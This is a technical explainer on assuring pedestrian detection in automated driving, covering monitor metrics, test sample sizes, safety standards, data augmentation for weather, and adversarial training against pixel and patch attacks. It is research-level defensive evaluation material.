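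Closed-loop tests include those parts, but someone has to choose the scenes. A mitigation that prevents collisions with simulated adults in daylight may do nothing for a child at dusk. Only field data avoid this problem, and they take a very long time to collect. A fleet would have to drive about 300 million kilometres without causing a fatal collision to show with 95% confidence that it causes fewer than one per 100 million kilometres. By then, the manufacturer will probably have changed the software, the sensors or the streets where the fleet drives, so it is hard to attribute the result to any single mitigation.

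### How to score a monitor

A runtime monitor needs its own measures because it only raises an alarm and doesn't correct the detector's errors. Suppose a detector gets 50 of 1,000 camera images wrong, and the monitor raises an alarm on 40 of those 50 and on 95 of the 950 the detector got right.

- The monitor's recall is the share of bad images that trigger an alarm, here 40/50, or 80%.
- Its false-alarm rate is the share of good images that trigger an alarm, here 95/950, or 10%.
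- The remaining accuracy rate is the share of all images that the detector gets right and the system still accepts, here 855/1,000, or 85.5%.
- The remaining error rate is the share that the detector gets wrong and the system accepts anyway, here 10/1,000, or 1%.

Some uncertainty benchmarks use the last two. The project's engineers suggested a remaining accuracy rate of 95% as an example target for pedestrian detection, with errors spread evenly over all scenarios. The other 5% could be images that the system rejects or images that it accepts and gets wrong, so such a target also needs a limit on the remaining error rate.

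Most monitors give each image a score and raise an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold that the engineers choose. A lower threshold catches more bad images but raises more false alarms. The ROC curve plots recall against the false-alarm rate for every threshold, and the area under it (AUROC) summarises the curve in one number. AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen bad image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen good one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect monitor has an AUROC of 1.

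A vehicle, however, runs at one threshold. Many papers therefore also report the false-alarm rate at 95% recall, often written FPR95. This is the share of good images that trigger an alarm when the threshold is set so that the monitor catches 95% of the bad ones. Some papers instead treat familiar images as the ones to find, and report the share of unfamiliar images the monitor accepts when it accepts 95% of the familiar ones. Figures from two papers may therefore not be comparable.

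These rates don't depend on how common bad images are, but the usefulness of an alarm does. Suppose the detector fails on 10 of 10,000 images. A monitor with 95% recall and a 10% false-alarm rate would catch nine or ten of those failures and raise 999 false alarms, so about 1% of its alarms would be genuine. At ten images a second, the car would get one false alarm every second on average, and it could not brake for each one.

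A monitor's score also depends on which images a paper counts as bad. In the example, a bad image is one that the detector gets wrong. Many studies of monitors instead count every image from a different data set as bad, even if the detector handles it correctly. The score is then a proxy for how well the monitor catches the detector's errors, because a monitor can be excellent at recognising snow when the detector already handles snow well.

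### How many pedestrians a test needs

Suppose the old network misses 1% of pedestrians and the new one 0.5%. Engineers want an 80% chance of confirming the difference at the usual 95% confidence level. If each network gets its own set of pedestrians, the number needed per network is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates, 1.96 comes from the confidence level and 0.84 from the 80% chance. With 0.01 and 0.005, the result is about 4,700 pedestrians. The old network would then miss about 47 of them and the new one about 23. Chance alone typically shifts the gap between two such counts by about 8, so a gap of 23 or 24 is just large enough to detect reliably.

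This calculation assumes that the pedestrians are independent, but successive video frames of the same person are correlated. With 28 frames per person, 4,700 frames show only 168 people. If the network finds each person in either all 28 frames or none, the engineers still need 4,700 people, or about 132,000 frames per network. More generally, they need 4,700 × (1 + (m − 1)ρ) frames, where m is the number of frames per person and ρ is the correlation between frames, from 0 to 1. With a correlation of 0.5, they need about 68,000 frames of some 2,400 people.

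Testing both networks on the same pedestrians requires a smaller sample, because only the pedestrians on whom the networks disagree affect the comparison. If the new network finds half of the people the old one missed and misses nobody new, about 1,600 independent pedestrians are enough. If it newly detects 0.8% of all pedestrians but newly misses 0.3%, the net gain is the same, but the engineers need about 3,450.

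These numbers apply to each claim separately. To show that the miss rate has halved in fog, the team needs that many pedestrians in fog. If only one pedestrian in ten is in the car's path, the team needs ten times as many in total to make the same claim about safety-relevant misses.

A detector that misses none of 3,000 independently sampled pedestrians could still have a true miss rate of about 0.1%, since a detector with that rate has a 5% chance of getting through the test without a miss. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million pedestrians, again with no misses.

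Training also introduces chance, which testing on more pedestrians does not remove. Training usually starts from random weights and shows the images in random order, so training the same network twice gives two different detectors. A large test can show that one detector is better than another, but the difference may come from a lucky training run instead of the mitigation. Nagel criticises benchmarks for usually reporting a single score per network without averaging over several runs.

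Valeo tried to produce variants of a network with much less training than starting from scratch each time. It took a trained network, abruptly increased the size of the weight adjustments, and let them shrink again over five passes through the data. In the first experiment, the resulting variants differed less from one another than networks trained from scratch. A second experiment tried other settings, but none matched the average and spread of five full trainings. Nagel thinks that five samples per setting were probably too few. A shortcut that understates the variation would make a mitigation look more reliable than it is, so repeated full training is still the safer method.

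### What the standards ask for

Under ISO 26262, a team analyses each hazard to assign an integrity level from A to D. For software, the standard recommends development and test methods for each level but sets no failure rates. A team can therefore argue that its software is safe because it applied the recommended methods, and the catalogues of mitigations work in roughly the same way.

ISO 21448 requires more. In the draft that KI Absicherung's engineers worked with, developers must define a quantitative acceptance criterion for each hazard, which they can divide among subsystems such as perception. The draft did not specify these criteria further, so every project has to set its own. The criterion limits the remaining risk of the hazard, so a team could meet it with six mitigations without discovering that four of them do nothing. To learn which ones matter, the team would have to test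 the system with each mitigation removed in turn.

ISO/TR 4804, a set of guidelines for automated driving, recommends combining qualitative and quantitative arguments. It describes the goals of avoiding unreasonable risk and being demonstrably safer than an average human driver.

In 2024, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800 on artificial intelligence in road vehicles. Fraunhofer IKS, a German research institute, says the document contains a detailed safety lifecycle for machine learning that emphasizes iteration. The institute applied the document's approach to detecting people near industrial machines, with steps that include defining safety requirements, collecting data, selecting an algorithm and evaluating its performance. These steps resemble the loop of the evidence workstreams. In 2022, Fraunhofer IAIS announced that the results of KI Absicherung would go to the committee for this standard.

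Going through such a loop does not settle what evidence would satisfy a given requirement. In a February 2025 presentation, the driverless-train project safe.trAIn (2025) still called matching evidence to requirements challenging. The safety requirements for a train are functions, such as detecting a person on the track, with a required integrity level, while machine-learning engineers supply properties and metrics of a network.

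## Does data augmentation reduce errors in weather, wear and unfamiliar places?

A detector trained on almost no foggy images will probably miss people in fog. The direct remedy is to film foggy roads and label the pedestrians, but fog is rare and labelling takes time. With data augmentation, engineers instead alter the images they already have and train the network on the altered copies.

The catalogues differ on data augmentation. Sämann and colleagues recommend it as a way to get more, and more varied, training images. Pavlitska and colleagues pair it with the problem of unfamiliar objects. Willers and colleagues do not name it among their ten approaches, though a team could count it as part of a strategy for collecting data. Augmentation could plausibly address three of the fourteen concerns in the later Bosch list: insufficient coverage of the operational design domain, mismatch between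 development data and the road, and brittleness.

### How engineers alter the images

The simplest alterations crop, rotate or mirror an image, and the label has to change to match. If a pedestrian's box runs from pixel 200 to pixel 250 in an image 1,000 pixels wide, the mirrored box runs from 750 to 800. Mirroring also puts oncoming traffic on the wrong side of the road. Changes to brightness or colour don't move the box, and neither do simulated noise and blur, which imitate an ageing sensor or a dirty lens.

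Fog is harder to imitate because it hides distant objects more than near ones. In the standard optical model, fog multiplies the contrast between two things at the same distance by

t = e^(−βd),

where d is the distance in metres and β is the density of the fog. Suppose the woman in the dark coat has a brightness of 30 and the wall just behind her has 90. In fog with β = 0.02 per metre, the difference of 60 shrinks to 22 at a distance of 50 metres, and to 8 at 100 metres. A program can apply this to a clear image if it knows how far away each pixel is.

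Style transfer repaints an image with the texture of another, often a painting. In a common method, one network turns both pictures into numerical features. The method then gives each feature x of the road image the mean μ and the spread σ that the same feature has in the painting:

x′ = σ(painting) × (x − μ(road)) / σ(road) + μ(painting).

Another network turns the result back into a picture. The woman's outline doesn't change, so her bounding box still fits, but her coat now has brushstrokes. This is meant to make the detector rely more on shape and less on texture, which noise or snow can spoil.

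Engineers can also render whole scenes in a simulator, or train a generative network to make images of a clear street look foggy or dark. The next section covers adversarial training, which adds images computed to fool the perception network.

### Tests on damaged images

In 2019, Hendrycks and Dietterich published ImageNet-C, a test in which networks classify photographs that a program has damaged. Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues extended the idea to object detectors, including some for street scenes, in *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (2019). They damaged test images in 15 ways, such as sensor noise, motion blur, snow, frost and fog, at five strengths each. The score is the average precision over all 75 versions. Teams must not train on any of the 15 corruptions, because the test is meant to measure how well a detector works on kinds of damage that were not in its training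 data.

Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector at the time, scored 36.4 out of 100 on undamaged images from Cityscapes, a set of urban street scenes, and 12.2 on damaged versions. Its score fell less, from 36.3 to 18.2, on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. Michaelis and colleagues note that Cityscapes contains many small objects.

How bad an image looks is a poor guide to how well a detector will perform on it. Simulated fog changes nearly every pixel but leaves local structure intact, so it lowers the detector's performance comparatively little. Impulse noise alters only a few pixels but lowers performance drastically.

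Michaelis and colleagues then trained the same detector on street scenes repainted in the style of randomly chosen paintings. Training only on the repainted images raised the score on damaged scenes from 12.2 to 14.7, but lowered the score on undamaged ones from 36.4 to 28.5. Training on both the original and the repainted images raised the score on damaged scenes from 12.2 to 17.2, a gain of 41%, and left the score on undamaged ones almost unchanged at 36.3.

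On COCO, the same combination gained 2.2 points on damaged images and lost 1.7 on undamaged ones. If these scores could simply be averaged over a car's driving time, the combination would raise the average only when more than about 44% of the images were damaged. Michaelis and colleagues also tried Faster R-CNN with a much larger backbone, the part of the network that extracts features. This gained 5.2 points on damaged COCO images and 5.0 on undamaged ones, without any repainted images. A larger network needs more computing power, which is scarce in a car, but the comparison shows that augmentation isn't the only way to improve a detector's performance on damaged images.

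### Real rain, snow and night

In the same study, Michaelis and colleagues tested whether the gains carry over to real weather, using BDD100K, a large collection of driving videos labelled by weather and time of day. They trained one set of detectors on clear-weather images and tested them in rain and snow, and trained another set on daytime images and tested them at night. For fog, they used Foggy Cityscapes, which adds simulated fog to real street scenes.

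| Test images | Ordinary training | With repainted copies added | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, 15 simulated corruptions | 12.2 | 17.2 | 5.0 |
| Cityscapes, densest simulated fog | 18.7 | 26.2 | 7.5 |
| BDD100K, real rain | 27.6 | 28.0 | 0.4 |
| BDD100K, real snow | 23.6 | 24.2 | 0.6 |
| BDD100K, real night | 21.5 | 22.5 | 1.0 |

The repainted copies helped in every row, and Michaelis and colleagues conclude that robustness to simulated damage is connected with robustness to real weather. But the gains are far smaller on the real images, partly because real rain in BDD100K did almost no harm to begin with. The detector had scored 27.8 in clear weather, and many images marked as rainy show only a wet road.

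Snow lowered the score by 4.2 points and darkness by 8.5. The repainted copies recovered about 14% of the loss in snow and 12% at night, compared with 42% in the densest simulated fog. The table doesn't show how much results varied between repeated training runs, so some of the smaller gains may be due to chance. Training only on repainted images lowered scores on real roads, with the night score falling from 21.5 to 16.8.

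Altered training images can work better when they imitate the conditions the car will meet. Michaelis and colleagues cite a driving study in which Volk and colleagues looked for rain scenes where a detector failed, added simulated rain to the detector's training images, and reported better performance in real rain.

None of these tests used images from an aged or dirty camera. The only evidence on wear comes from simulated noise and blur, which are the nearest substitute.

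### Why gains shrink on new kinds of damage

Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) argue in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* that augmentation mostly helps against damage that resembles the augmentation. For example, laying several shifted copies of a picture on top of one another makes it look blurred, and a network trained on such pictures does better on motion blur even though its training data included none. Keeping the test corruptions out of training, as the benchmarks require, therefore doesn't guarantee that the training data contains nothing like them.

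To test the explanation, they combined nine basic alterations in all 512 possible ways and trained a network on small photographs with each combination. They measured how far each combination was from each type of damage with

distance = min over a of ‖f(a) − f(c)‖,

where f(a) is the average change that an altered training sample makes to a network's internal features, and f(c) is the average change that the damage makes. Taking the minimum means that only the most similar sample counts. For 12 of the 15 types of damage, the rank correlation between this distance and the network's error was above 0.6. The combinations with the most similar sample tended to make the fewest errors.

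They then built ten new kinds of damage that were as unlike those in ImageNet-C as possible. An ordinary network had about the same error on them (57.7%) as on ImageNet-C (58.1%). The table below gives the reduction in error relative to that network, in percentage points.

| Augmentation method | Reduction on ImageNet-C | Reduction on the new damage |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAugment, a learned mix of basic alterations | 3.1 | 2.0 |
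| Patch Gaussian, noise in square patches | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix, a blend of several altered versions | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix together | 17.1 | 9.4 |

Every augmentation method kept some of its advantage on the new damage, but AugMix and Patch Gaussian, which looked equally good on ImageNet-C, no longer did. Five robust networks that did not rely mainly on augmentation showed no such pattern of losses, so the new images were probably not simply harder. Broader mixtures of augmentations generally kept more of their advantage.

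They also trained networks on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur and tested them on impulse noise. The error stayed low until almost none of the training images contained impulse noise. A few images of a rare condition may therefore be enough, if engineers know which condition to include.

### Unfamiliar photographs

Augmentation is supposed to help in unfamiliar places too, where the image is undamaged but the streets and objects look different. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 networks trained to classify photographs under 213 conditions. They first had to separate robustness from general accuracy, because a network that is better at everything will also score higher on unfamiliar photographs.

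They therefore used the networks with ordinary training to predict, from accuracy on the standard test, what accuracy a network should reach on the unfamiliar photographs. They define

effective robustness = actual accuracy − predicted accuracy,

with both accuracies measured on the unfamiliar photographs. If ordinary networks with 90% on the standard test usually reach 80% on the unfamiliar photographs, a network that reaches 90% and 80% has an effective robustness of zero, even if it uses the latest augmentation.

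The correlation between effective robustness on simulated corruptions and on ImageNetV2, a newly collected version of the standard test set, was only 0.24. Training on images with added blur or changed brightness gave no substantial effective robustness on newly collected photographs. The main exception was training on much larger and more varied collections of real images, which helped only some networks and, at best, reduced the loss of accuracy on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 to 7.5 percentage points.

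This evidence is indirect for road vehicles, because the networks classified whole photographs without having to locate anyone, and ImageNetV2 contains no systematic fog or darkness. Augmentation also did better on another natural test set, which shows familiar objects as paintings, sculptures and other renditions. DeepAugment combined with AugMix had an effective robustness of 11.2 points on that set. Mintun and colleagues suggest that researchers may have reached conflicting conclusions because simulated damage should help with real images that resemble it and do little for others.

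A fair test of whether augmentation helps cars in unfamiliar places would be to train a detector on data from one country, with and without augmentation, and count its errors in another. Michaelis and colleagues varied the weather and time of day in their driving tests, but not the country.

### How closely simulated weather matches the real thing

In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) compared simulated and real weather using segmentation networks, which label every pixel of an image. They took networks trained on Cityscapes and tested each one on Cityscapes images with the 15 simulated corruptions at medium strength, and on ACDC, a set of real street images in fog, rain, snow and darkness. Then they calculated how well the simulated scores predicted the real ones across networks.

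| Simulated damage | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| average of all 15 types | all ACDC images | 0.759 |
| snow | snow | 0.867 |
| frost | fog | 0.680 |
| fog | fog | 0.349 |
| changed brightness | night | 0.270 |

Networks' scores on simulated snow account for about 75% of the variation in their scores in real snow (the squared correlation), but their scores on simulated fog account for only 12% of the variation in real fog. One likely reason is that this benchmark simulates fog by laying a cloudy texture over the whole picture, and the texture does not thicken with distance as real fog does. Scores on simulated frost predicted performance in real fog better than scores on simulated fog did.

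Agnihotri and colleagues conclude from the average that developers can compare networks without photographing bad weather. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) draws the same conclusion from a near-identical analysis. The results for fog and night do not support that conclusion for those conditions. The correlations also use raw scores, so part of the agreement may come from some networks being better overall, a problem Taori and colleagues corrected for. The analysis compares segmentation methods with one another, so it does not test whether training on simulated fog helps in real fog.

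*Suppress and Diversify* (2026) still describes augmentation as a dominant line of research on corruption robustness that "consistently improves robustness", which is a fair summary of the results on simulated benchmarks.

An alternative is to film real bad weather and have another network label the footage. *Real-World Perception for Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather* (2026) used SAM3, a large general-purpose segmentation network, to label footage from 25 real driving scenarios. After further training on these labels, the detector YOLOv8 gained 16.04% in mean average precision and reached 50.23% on average. The gain was 28.65% in motorway fog and 32.73% in direct sunlight in a residential area.

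These gains are much larger than those Michaelis and colleagues found on real images in 2019, but the detectors and test data differ, and training on real fog is a more direct remedy than training on images restyled as paintings. Automatic labels also carry a risk, because if SAM3 misses a pedestrian, the detector is trained to treat that part of the image as empty road. The paper concludes that cameras still face physical limits in such conditions and that safe operation will require combining them with active sensors.

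### What happens to pedestrians

Michaelis and colleagues report their driving results as average precision over all object classes, not counts of missed pedestrians. Cityscapes has eight classes for detection, including people, cars, trucks and trains. The gain of 5.0 points on damaged scenes could mean that every class improved by 5 points, or that seven classes improved by 6 points each and pedestrians got 2 points worse. A safety case for emergency braking would need the figure for pedestrians alone.

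It would also need that figure by distance. Suppose the simulated car from the first section drives at 70 km/h in fog with β = 0.02. The fog leaves 21% of a stationary pedestrian's contrast at 78 metres, where the warning comes, and 62% at 24 metres, the last point at which the car can stop. An augmentation that lets the detector find her at 40 metres instead of 20 prevents the collision. Finding her at 75 metres instead of 60 makes no difference to whether the car hits her, because it can already stop in time from 60.

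For partly hidden pedestrians, engineers can blank out random patches of the training images so that the network learns to recognize a person from the visible part. Mintun and colleagues tested a rough analogue of this problem, photographs with regions hidden by a checkerboard pattern. AutoAugment reduced the classification error on these from 49.4% to 43.8%. Style transfer raised it to 52.8%, and raised the error on images with added sparkles from 32.4% to 37.0%, although it reduced the average error on ImageNet-C by 5.7 points. These results are for classifying whole photographs, not detecting pedestrians behind parked cars, but they show that the kind of augmentation that worked best for Michaelis and colleagues can increase errors in a particular condition while reducing the average.

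### Generated images for rare cases

Generated images are most attractive where real ones are scarce. Engineers can use a simulator to put a wheelchair user on every crossing, and the simulator can label each one's bounding box exactly. But a simulated scene contains only what someone thought to include. Abrecht and colleagues recommend recording under varied real conditions partly because real roads supply details that no one specified. They also cite an experiment on synthetic images in which the attributes of the generated pedestrians strongly affected how well a detector found them. If a simulator offers only eight pedestrian figures, the choice of figures may therefore matter a good deal.

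Willers and colleagues warn that synthetic images can look realistic to a person while their pixel values differ significantly from those of camera images. They were writing about test data, where this difference makes the results meaningless. If a network is trained on such images, it could learn to recognise wheelchair users by some peculiarity of the simulator's graphics and then fail to recognise real ones.

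The evidence that generated images reduce misses of rare road users is weak. Neither the result with simulated rain nor the finding that a few similar images are enough involved a rare kind of person. The first concerns a common condition, and the second comes from small photographs with added noise.

The missing experiment could be small. Suppose a detector misses 20% of wheelchair users and the team hopes that generated images will reduce this to 10%. By the formula in the previous section, about 200 real wheelchair users per network would give an 80% chance of confirming the improvement, as long as each is a different person in a different scene. The team would also have to check that the detector had not become worse at finding people on foot. That check needs far more people, because the miss rate for people on foot is lower and a small rise in it could cancel the benefit. If wheelchair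 users make up one in 1,000 pedestrians, halving their miss rate prevents one miss per 10,000 pedestrians, while a rise in everyone else's miss rate from 1% to 1.01% would add about one.

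## Does adversarial training protect a driving system?

Data augmentation prepares a network for accidental damage to images, such as noise or snow, but people can also alter images on purpose. An adversarial example is an input changed, often too slightly for a person to notice, to make the network give a wrong answer. In adversarial training, engineers create such examples and train the network to get them right.

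A simplified detector shows why tiny changes can matter. Suppose it calculates its confidence for the woman in the dark coat by multiplying each of the 5,000 pixels in her box by a weight of plus or minus 0.000005 and adding the results. She scores 0.6. If someone shifts every pixel by 8 levels, on a brightness scale of 0 to 255, in the harmful direction, her score drops by 5,000 × 8 × 0.000005, or 0.2. At 0.4 she is below the threshold of 0.448, so the detector misses her. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move her score by about 0.003. Real networks are more complicated than a weighted sum, but Pavlitska and colleagues mention a similar fragility as a reason why poor training may not fully explain why tiny changes matter.

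### What the attacker can do

A threat model is an assumption about what an attacker can change. Willers and colleagues say that no threat model holds by default, so each project must choose and justify one. In most research, the attacker can change every pixel of the finished image by a small amount, often at most 8 brightness levels. To do this to a car, the attacker would need access to the memory that holds the camera image. Willers and colleagues think this threat is probably negligible because it does not scale to many cars.

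A physical attacker instead changes the scene, for instance by putting a printed patch on an object, or puts a sticker on the camera. A patch covers only part of the image but can change those pixels by a large amount. Willers and colleagues consider these attacks much more scalable because nobody has to hack into a vehicle. One patch at a junction could affect every passing car that runs a susceptible network.

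### Training on the worst case

Ordinary training looks for weights that give a low average loss, a number that grows as the network's answers get worse. Adversarial training looks for weights that give a low average loss under attack:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ in Δ of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

- x is a training image and y is the correct answer, such as the true boxes.
- δ is an alteration of the image, and Δ is the set of alterations that the threat model allows.
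- f_θ is the network with weights θ, and L is the loss.
- The maximum is the worst loss that an allowed alteration can cause on this image.
- The minimum is the engineers' part: they adjust θ to make the average of these worst losses as small as possible.

The worst alteration lowers the confidence for the woman in the dark coat by 0.2. Training should change the weights until the confidence for her stays above 0.448 even with that alteration.

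Finding the exact worst alteration for a large network is usually infeasible, so engineers approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD changes the pixels in small steps, each chosen to raise the loss, and keeps the total change within the allowed limit. With ten steps per image, training takes roughly ten times as much computation, though faster methods exist.

### Why only two defences survived

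By 2020, attackers had broken most published defences. Willers and colleagues list three kinds. Distillation trains a second network on the output probabilities of a first. Input transformations, such as JPEG compression, are meant to remove an attacker's alterations before the image reaches the network. Gradient obfuscation makes it hard to calculate which pixel changes would raise the loss, but the harmful alterations still exist, and an attacker can find them by approximating the calculation. A defence gives little protection unless it withstands adaptive attackers, who know the defence and design their attacks around it.

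Willers and colleagues accepted two defences. The first, adversarial training with projected gradient descent (PGD), offers no guarantee because a stronger attack may exist, but engineers can train against rotations or stickers instead of limited pixel changes. The second, a certified defence, calculates a region guaranteed to contain every internal value that an allowed alteration could produce. If the correct answer scores highest everywhere in that region, no allowed alteration can change it. In 2020, this defence made training considerably longer.

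RobustBench, a public ranking of image classifiers under a fixed set of four attacks, includes one network with such a proof. The proof covers 32.24% of the test images, and the network got 32.64% right under attack, so its true robustness lies between the two. But it classified only 44.73% of the unaltered images correctly. RobustBench concentrates on defences without proofs, so better certified networks may exist. Li, Chen and Hu (2023) write in *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors* that, for object detectors, certified methods work only against quite tiny alterations.

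They also re-tested earlier defences for detectors, including AARD, which had a published average precision of 41.5 under attack. When they let the attack take smaller steps, using the released code and the same pixel budget, AARD's score fell to 0.7, below the 1.3 of an undefended detector. AARD used an extra network to recognise altered images, but that network only worked for large changes, so several small ones got past it.

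Some claims of robustness in segmenting street scenes also failed under stronger attacks. *Dynamic Divide-and-Conquer Adversarial Training for Robust Semantic Segmentation* (2020) reported making networks more robust on Cityscapes, with a smaller loss of performance on unaltered images than standard adversarial training causes. Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity (2024), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation*, doubted such results because adversarial training normally causes a noticeable loss. They attacked each image with ten methods and kept the most damaging result. The score of the network trained with the 2020 method fell from 63.90 to 0.01. Other networks trained on half altered and half ordinary images also scored near zero, while those trained only on altered images kept some robustness. Croce, Singh and Hein (2023), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training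 of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models*, had already found earlier attempts weak or "completely non-robust".

### What adversarial training achieves and what it costs

The table compares ordinary and adversarially trained networks on three tasks, all with a budget of about 8 levels per pixel. The measures differ between tasks, so only the two rows for the same task are comparable.

| Task | Training | Unaltered images | Under attack |
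|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying small pictures (CIFAR-10, accuracy) | ordinary | 94.78 | 0.0 |
| | adversarial | 93.68 | 73.71 |
| Detecting objects (PASCAL VOC, average precision) | ordinary | 80.4 | 0.0 |
| | adversarial | 69.7 | 32.2 |
| Segmenting street scenes (Cityscapes, mean overlap) | ordinary | 66.28 | 0.00 |
| | adversarial | 31.19 | 20.29 |

The classifier was the top entry on RobustBench in April 2026. A PGD-trained network from 2018 reaches 44.04% under attack, so robustness has improved a lot, partly through scale. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) describes training the top network on 500 million samples, though CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images. Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023) found in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* that extra computing power helps adversarial training less than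 it helps ordinary training. A network called MeanSparse scored higher under the standard attacks, at 75.28%, but a stronger attack cut this to 73.10%.

The 1.1-point gap probably understates how much accuracy the classifier loses for its robustness, because the ordinary network in that comparison is older and smaller. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 robust classifiers with several ordinary ones. The best ordinary network on CIFAR-10 reaches 99.5%, and the top robust one makes more than twelve times as many mistakes on unaltered pictures. Compared with ordinary networks of the same or similar design, robust classifiers lose an average of 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 points on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, even though the budget on ImageNet is only half as large. These design-matched figures are the fairer measure of the accuracy lost to adversarial training, but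 more than half of the CIFAR-10 matches use a related design because Bunzel found no published score for the exact one.

Detectors and segmentation networks lose more accuracy. The detector in the table loses 10.7 points, even though Li and colleagues improved the method by starting from an adversarially trained backbone. Without that backbone, the same kind of detector scored 58.5 on unaltered images and 19.0 under attack.

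The segmentation network loses more than half of its score. Its pixel accuracy under attack is 69.84%, much higher than its mean overlap of 20.29, but pixel accuracy mostly reflects large areas such as road and buildings, which account for most pixels. Halmosi and colleagues found that small objects are often easier to attack even when large ones are robust. They suggest that the networks from Croce and colleagues, which had the best pixel accuracy under attack, protect large objects at the expense of small ones. This matters for pedestrians, who cover few pixels until the car is close.

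Some variants of adversarial training may reduce the loss of accuracy on unaltered images. *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models* (2026) tested one on networks that identify where a photograph was taken. One network trained this way found the right place for 47.3% of the attacked images and lost 4.6 points on unaltered ones. Plain adversarial training reached 56.1% but lost roughly three times as many points, and it gave no robustness when the loss was limited to 5 points. Recognising a place is a different task from finding a pedestrian, so the variant may not reduce the loss in detectors.

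### Patches and printed clothing

The figures so far concern small pixel changes, which Willers and colleagues consider a negligible threat to cars. There is less evidence on physical patterns. In *PBCAT*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested detectors against a patch placed on people and two printed clothing patterns, AdvTexture and AdvCaT, all designed to hide the person. They gave the attacker full knowledge of each detector and its defence.

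The experiment compared detectors trained in three ways: ordinarily, with small changes to every pixel, and with a combined method called PBCAT. PBCAT places a patch inside about half of the objects' boxes, keeps the parts of the patch that affect the loss most, and adds small changes across the whole image. The scores are average precision for detecting people.

| Detector | Training | Patch | AdvTexture clothing | AdvCaT clothing |
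|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | ordinary | 37.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| | small pixel changes | 56.1 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| | PBCAT | 77.6 | 60.2 | 56.4 |
| FCOS | ordinary | 53.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| | small pixel changes | 29.9 | 30.1 | 17.7 |
| | PBCAT | 58.0 | 55.1 | 26.0 |
| DN-DETR | ordinary | 2.4 | 0.3 | 2.8 |
| | small pixel changes | 23.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| | PBCAT | 56.3 | 16.8 | 56.8 |

PBCAT beat ordinary training in every column. Training on small pixel changes was much less reliable. It helped Faster R-CNN against all three patterns, but it made FCOS far worse against the patch, and DN-DETR still failed against the clothing. So a good score on a pixel benchmark does not show that a detector will withstand a sticker.

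Faster R-CNN trained on patches alone scored 35.4 against the patch, slightly below the same detector without adversarial training. Adding small changes to the whole image during training raised the score to 72.8. Larger training patches did not solve the problem, and the largest ones lowered the scores. Li and colleagues guess that a large patch destroys so much of the object that the network has little left to learn from.

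Ten other defences, most of which try to mask suspicious areas or smooth out unusual internal values, performed poorly. The best scored 64.4 against the patch, and none scored above 6 against either clothing pattern.

PBCAT lowered Faster R-CNN's score on ordinary photographs of people only slightly, from 96.2 to 95.4. The drop was much larger on PASCAL VOC, which has twenty classes of object. The normally trained detector was already close to the maximum score on the photographs of people.

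Li and colleagues inserted the patterns into the images digitally, which they argue is a harder test than a physical one because printing errors and changing light usually weaken an attack. This argument is reasonable for a given pattern, but it doesn't apply to a different kind of pattern, such as a sticker on a car. They also ran the detector on four videos of people wearing the clothing, indoors and outdoors, and report that it detected the people "in most frames". None of these tests involved a moving vehicle.

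For braking, detecting a person in most frames may be enough. The simulated car gets 28 images before it is too late to stop. If a pattern hid its wearer in 90% of images, independently, it would hide the wearer in all 28 only about 5% of the time. Successive images are similar, so the real figure would be higher. A closed-loop test with and without adversarial training would measure that figure directly.

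### Weather, noise and unfamiliar images

A network that is correct under every change of up to 8 levels is also correct under random noise of that size. However, ordinary detectors may already handle noise this weak, as the weighted-sum example suggests. The adversarially trained detector also starts 10.7 points behind, so it could be more stable under noise and still miss more people.

At 50 metres, the fog in the previous section's example removes 38 levels of contrast between the woman and the wall behind her, so at least one of them must change by 19 levels or more, far beyond the training budget of 8. Adversarial training within that budget gives no assurance about such changes. If it works like the augmentations that Mintun and colleagues studied, it should help most with damage that resembles the training alterations, so probably more with fine noise than with fog.

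The available findings are mixed on whether adversarial training helps with image changes absent from training. RobustBench gives resistance to such changes as one reason to study pixel budgets. Abrecht and colleagues warn that adversarial training can weaken a network against some other disturbances. In the PBCAT study, Faster R-CNN scored 86.4 on unattacked images of computer-generated people after ordinary training, and 92.5 after either PBCAT or the better of two pixel-based methods. All the detectors had trained on real photographs, so adversarial training may help with unfamiliar images. But the test used only 130 backgrounds, and the two robust detectors also had different backbones.

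A team considering adversarial training for a car would have to test the detector in real snow, rain and darkness, and count missed pedestrians separately and by distance. In the simulated braking system, a pedestrian covers about a tenth as many pixels at the warning distance as at the last point where the car can stop.

### Is the threat large enough?

Bunzel compares the loss of accuracy to an insurance premium, and suggests that 2 points may be acceptable while 10 may make a network unusable. Whether the premium is worth paying depends on how often attacks happen. If adversarial training costs c points on ordinary images and gains g points under attack, it raises the average score only when the share of attacked images is above

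c / (c + g).

For the detector on PASCAL VOC, c is 10.7 and g is about 32, so a quarter of all images would have to be under attack for adversarial training to break even. For PBCAT on photographs of people, c is 0.8 and g is 40.3 against the patch, so the share is about one image in 50. It is unlikely that one pedestrian in 50 will wear a pattern designed to defeat a particular detector.

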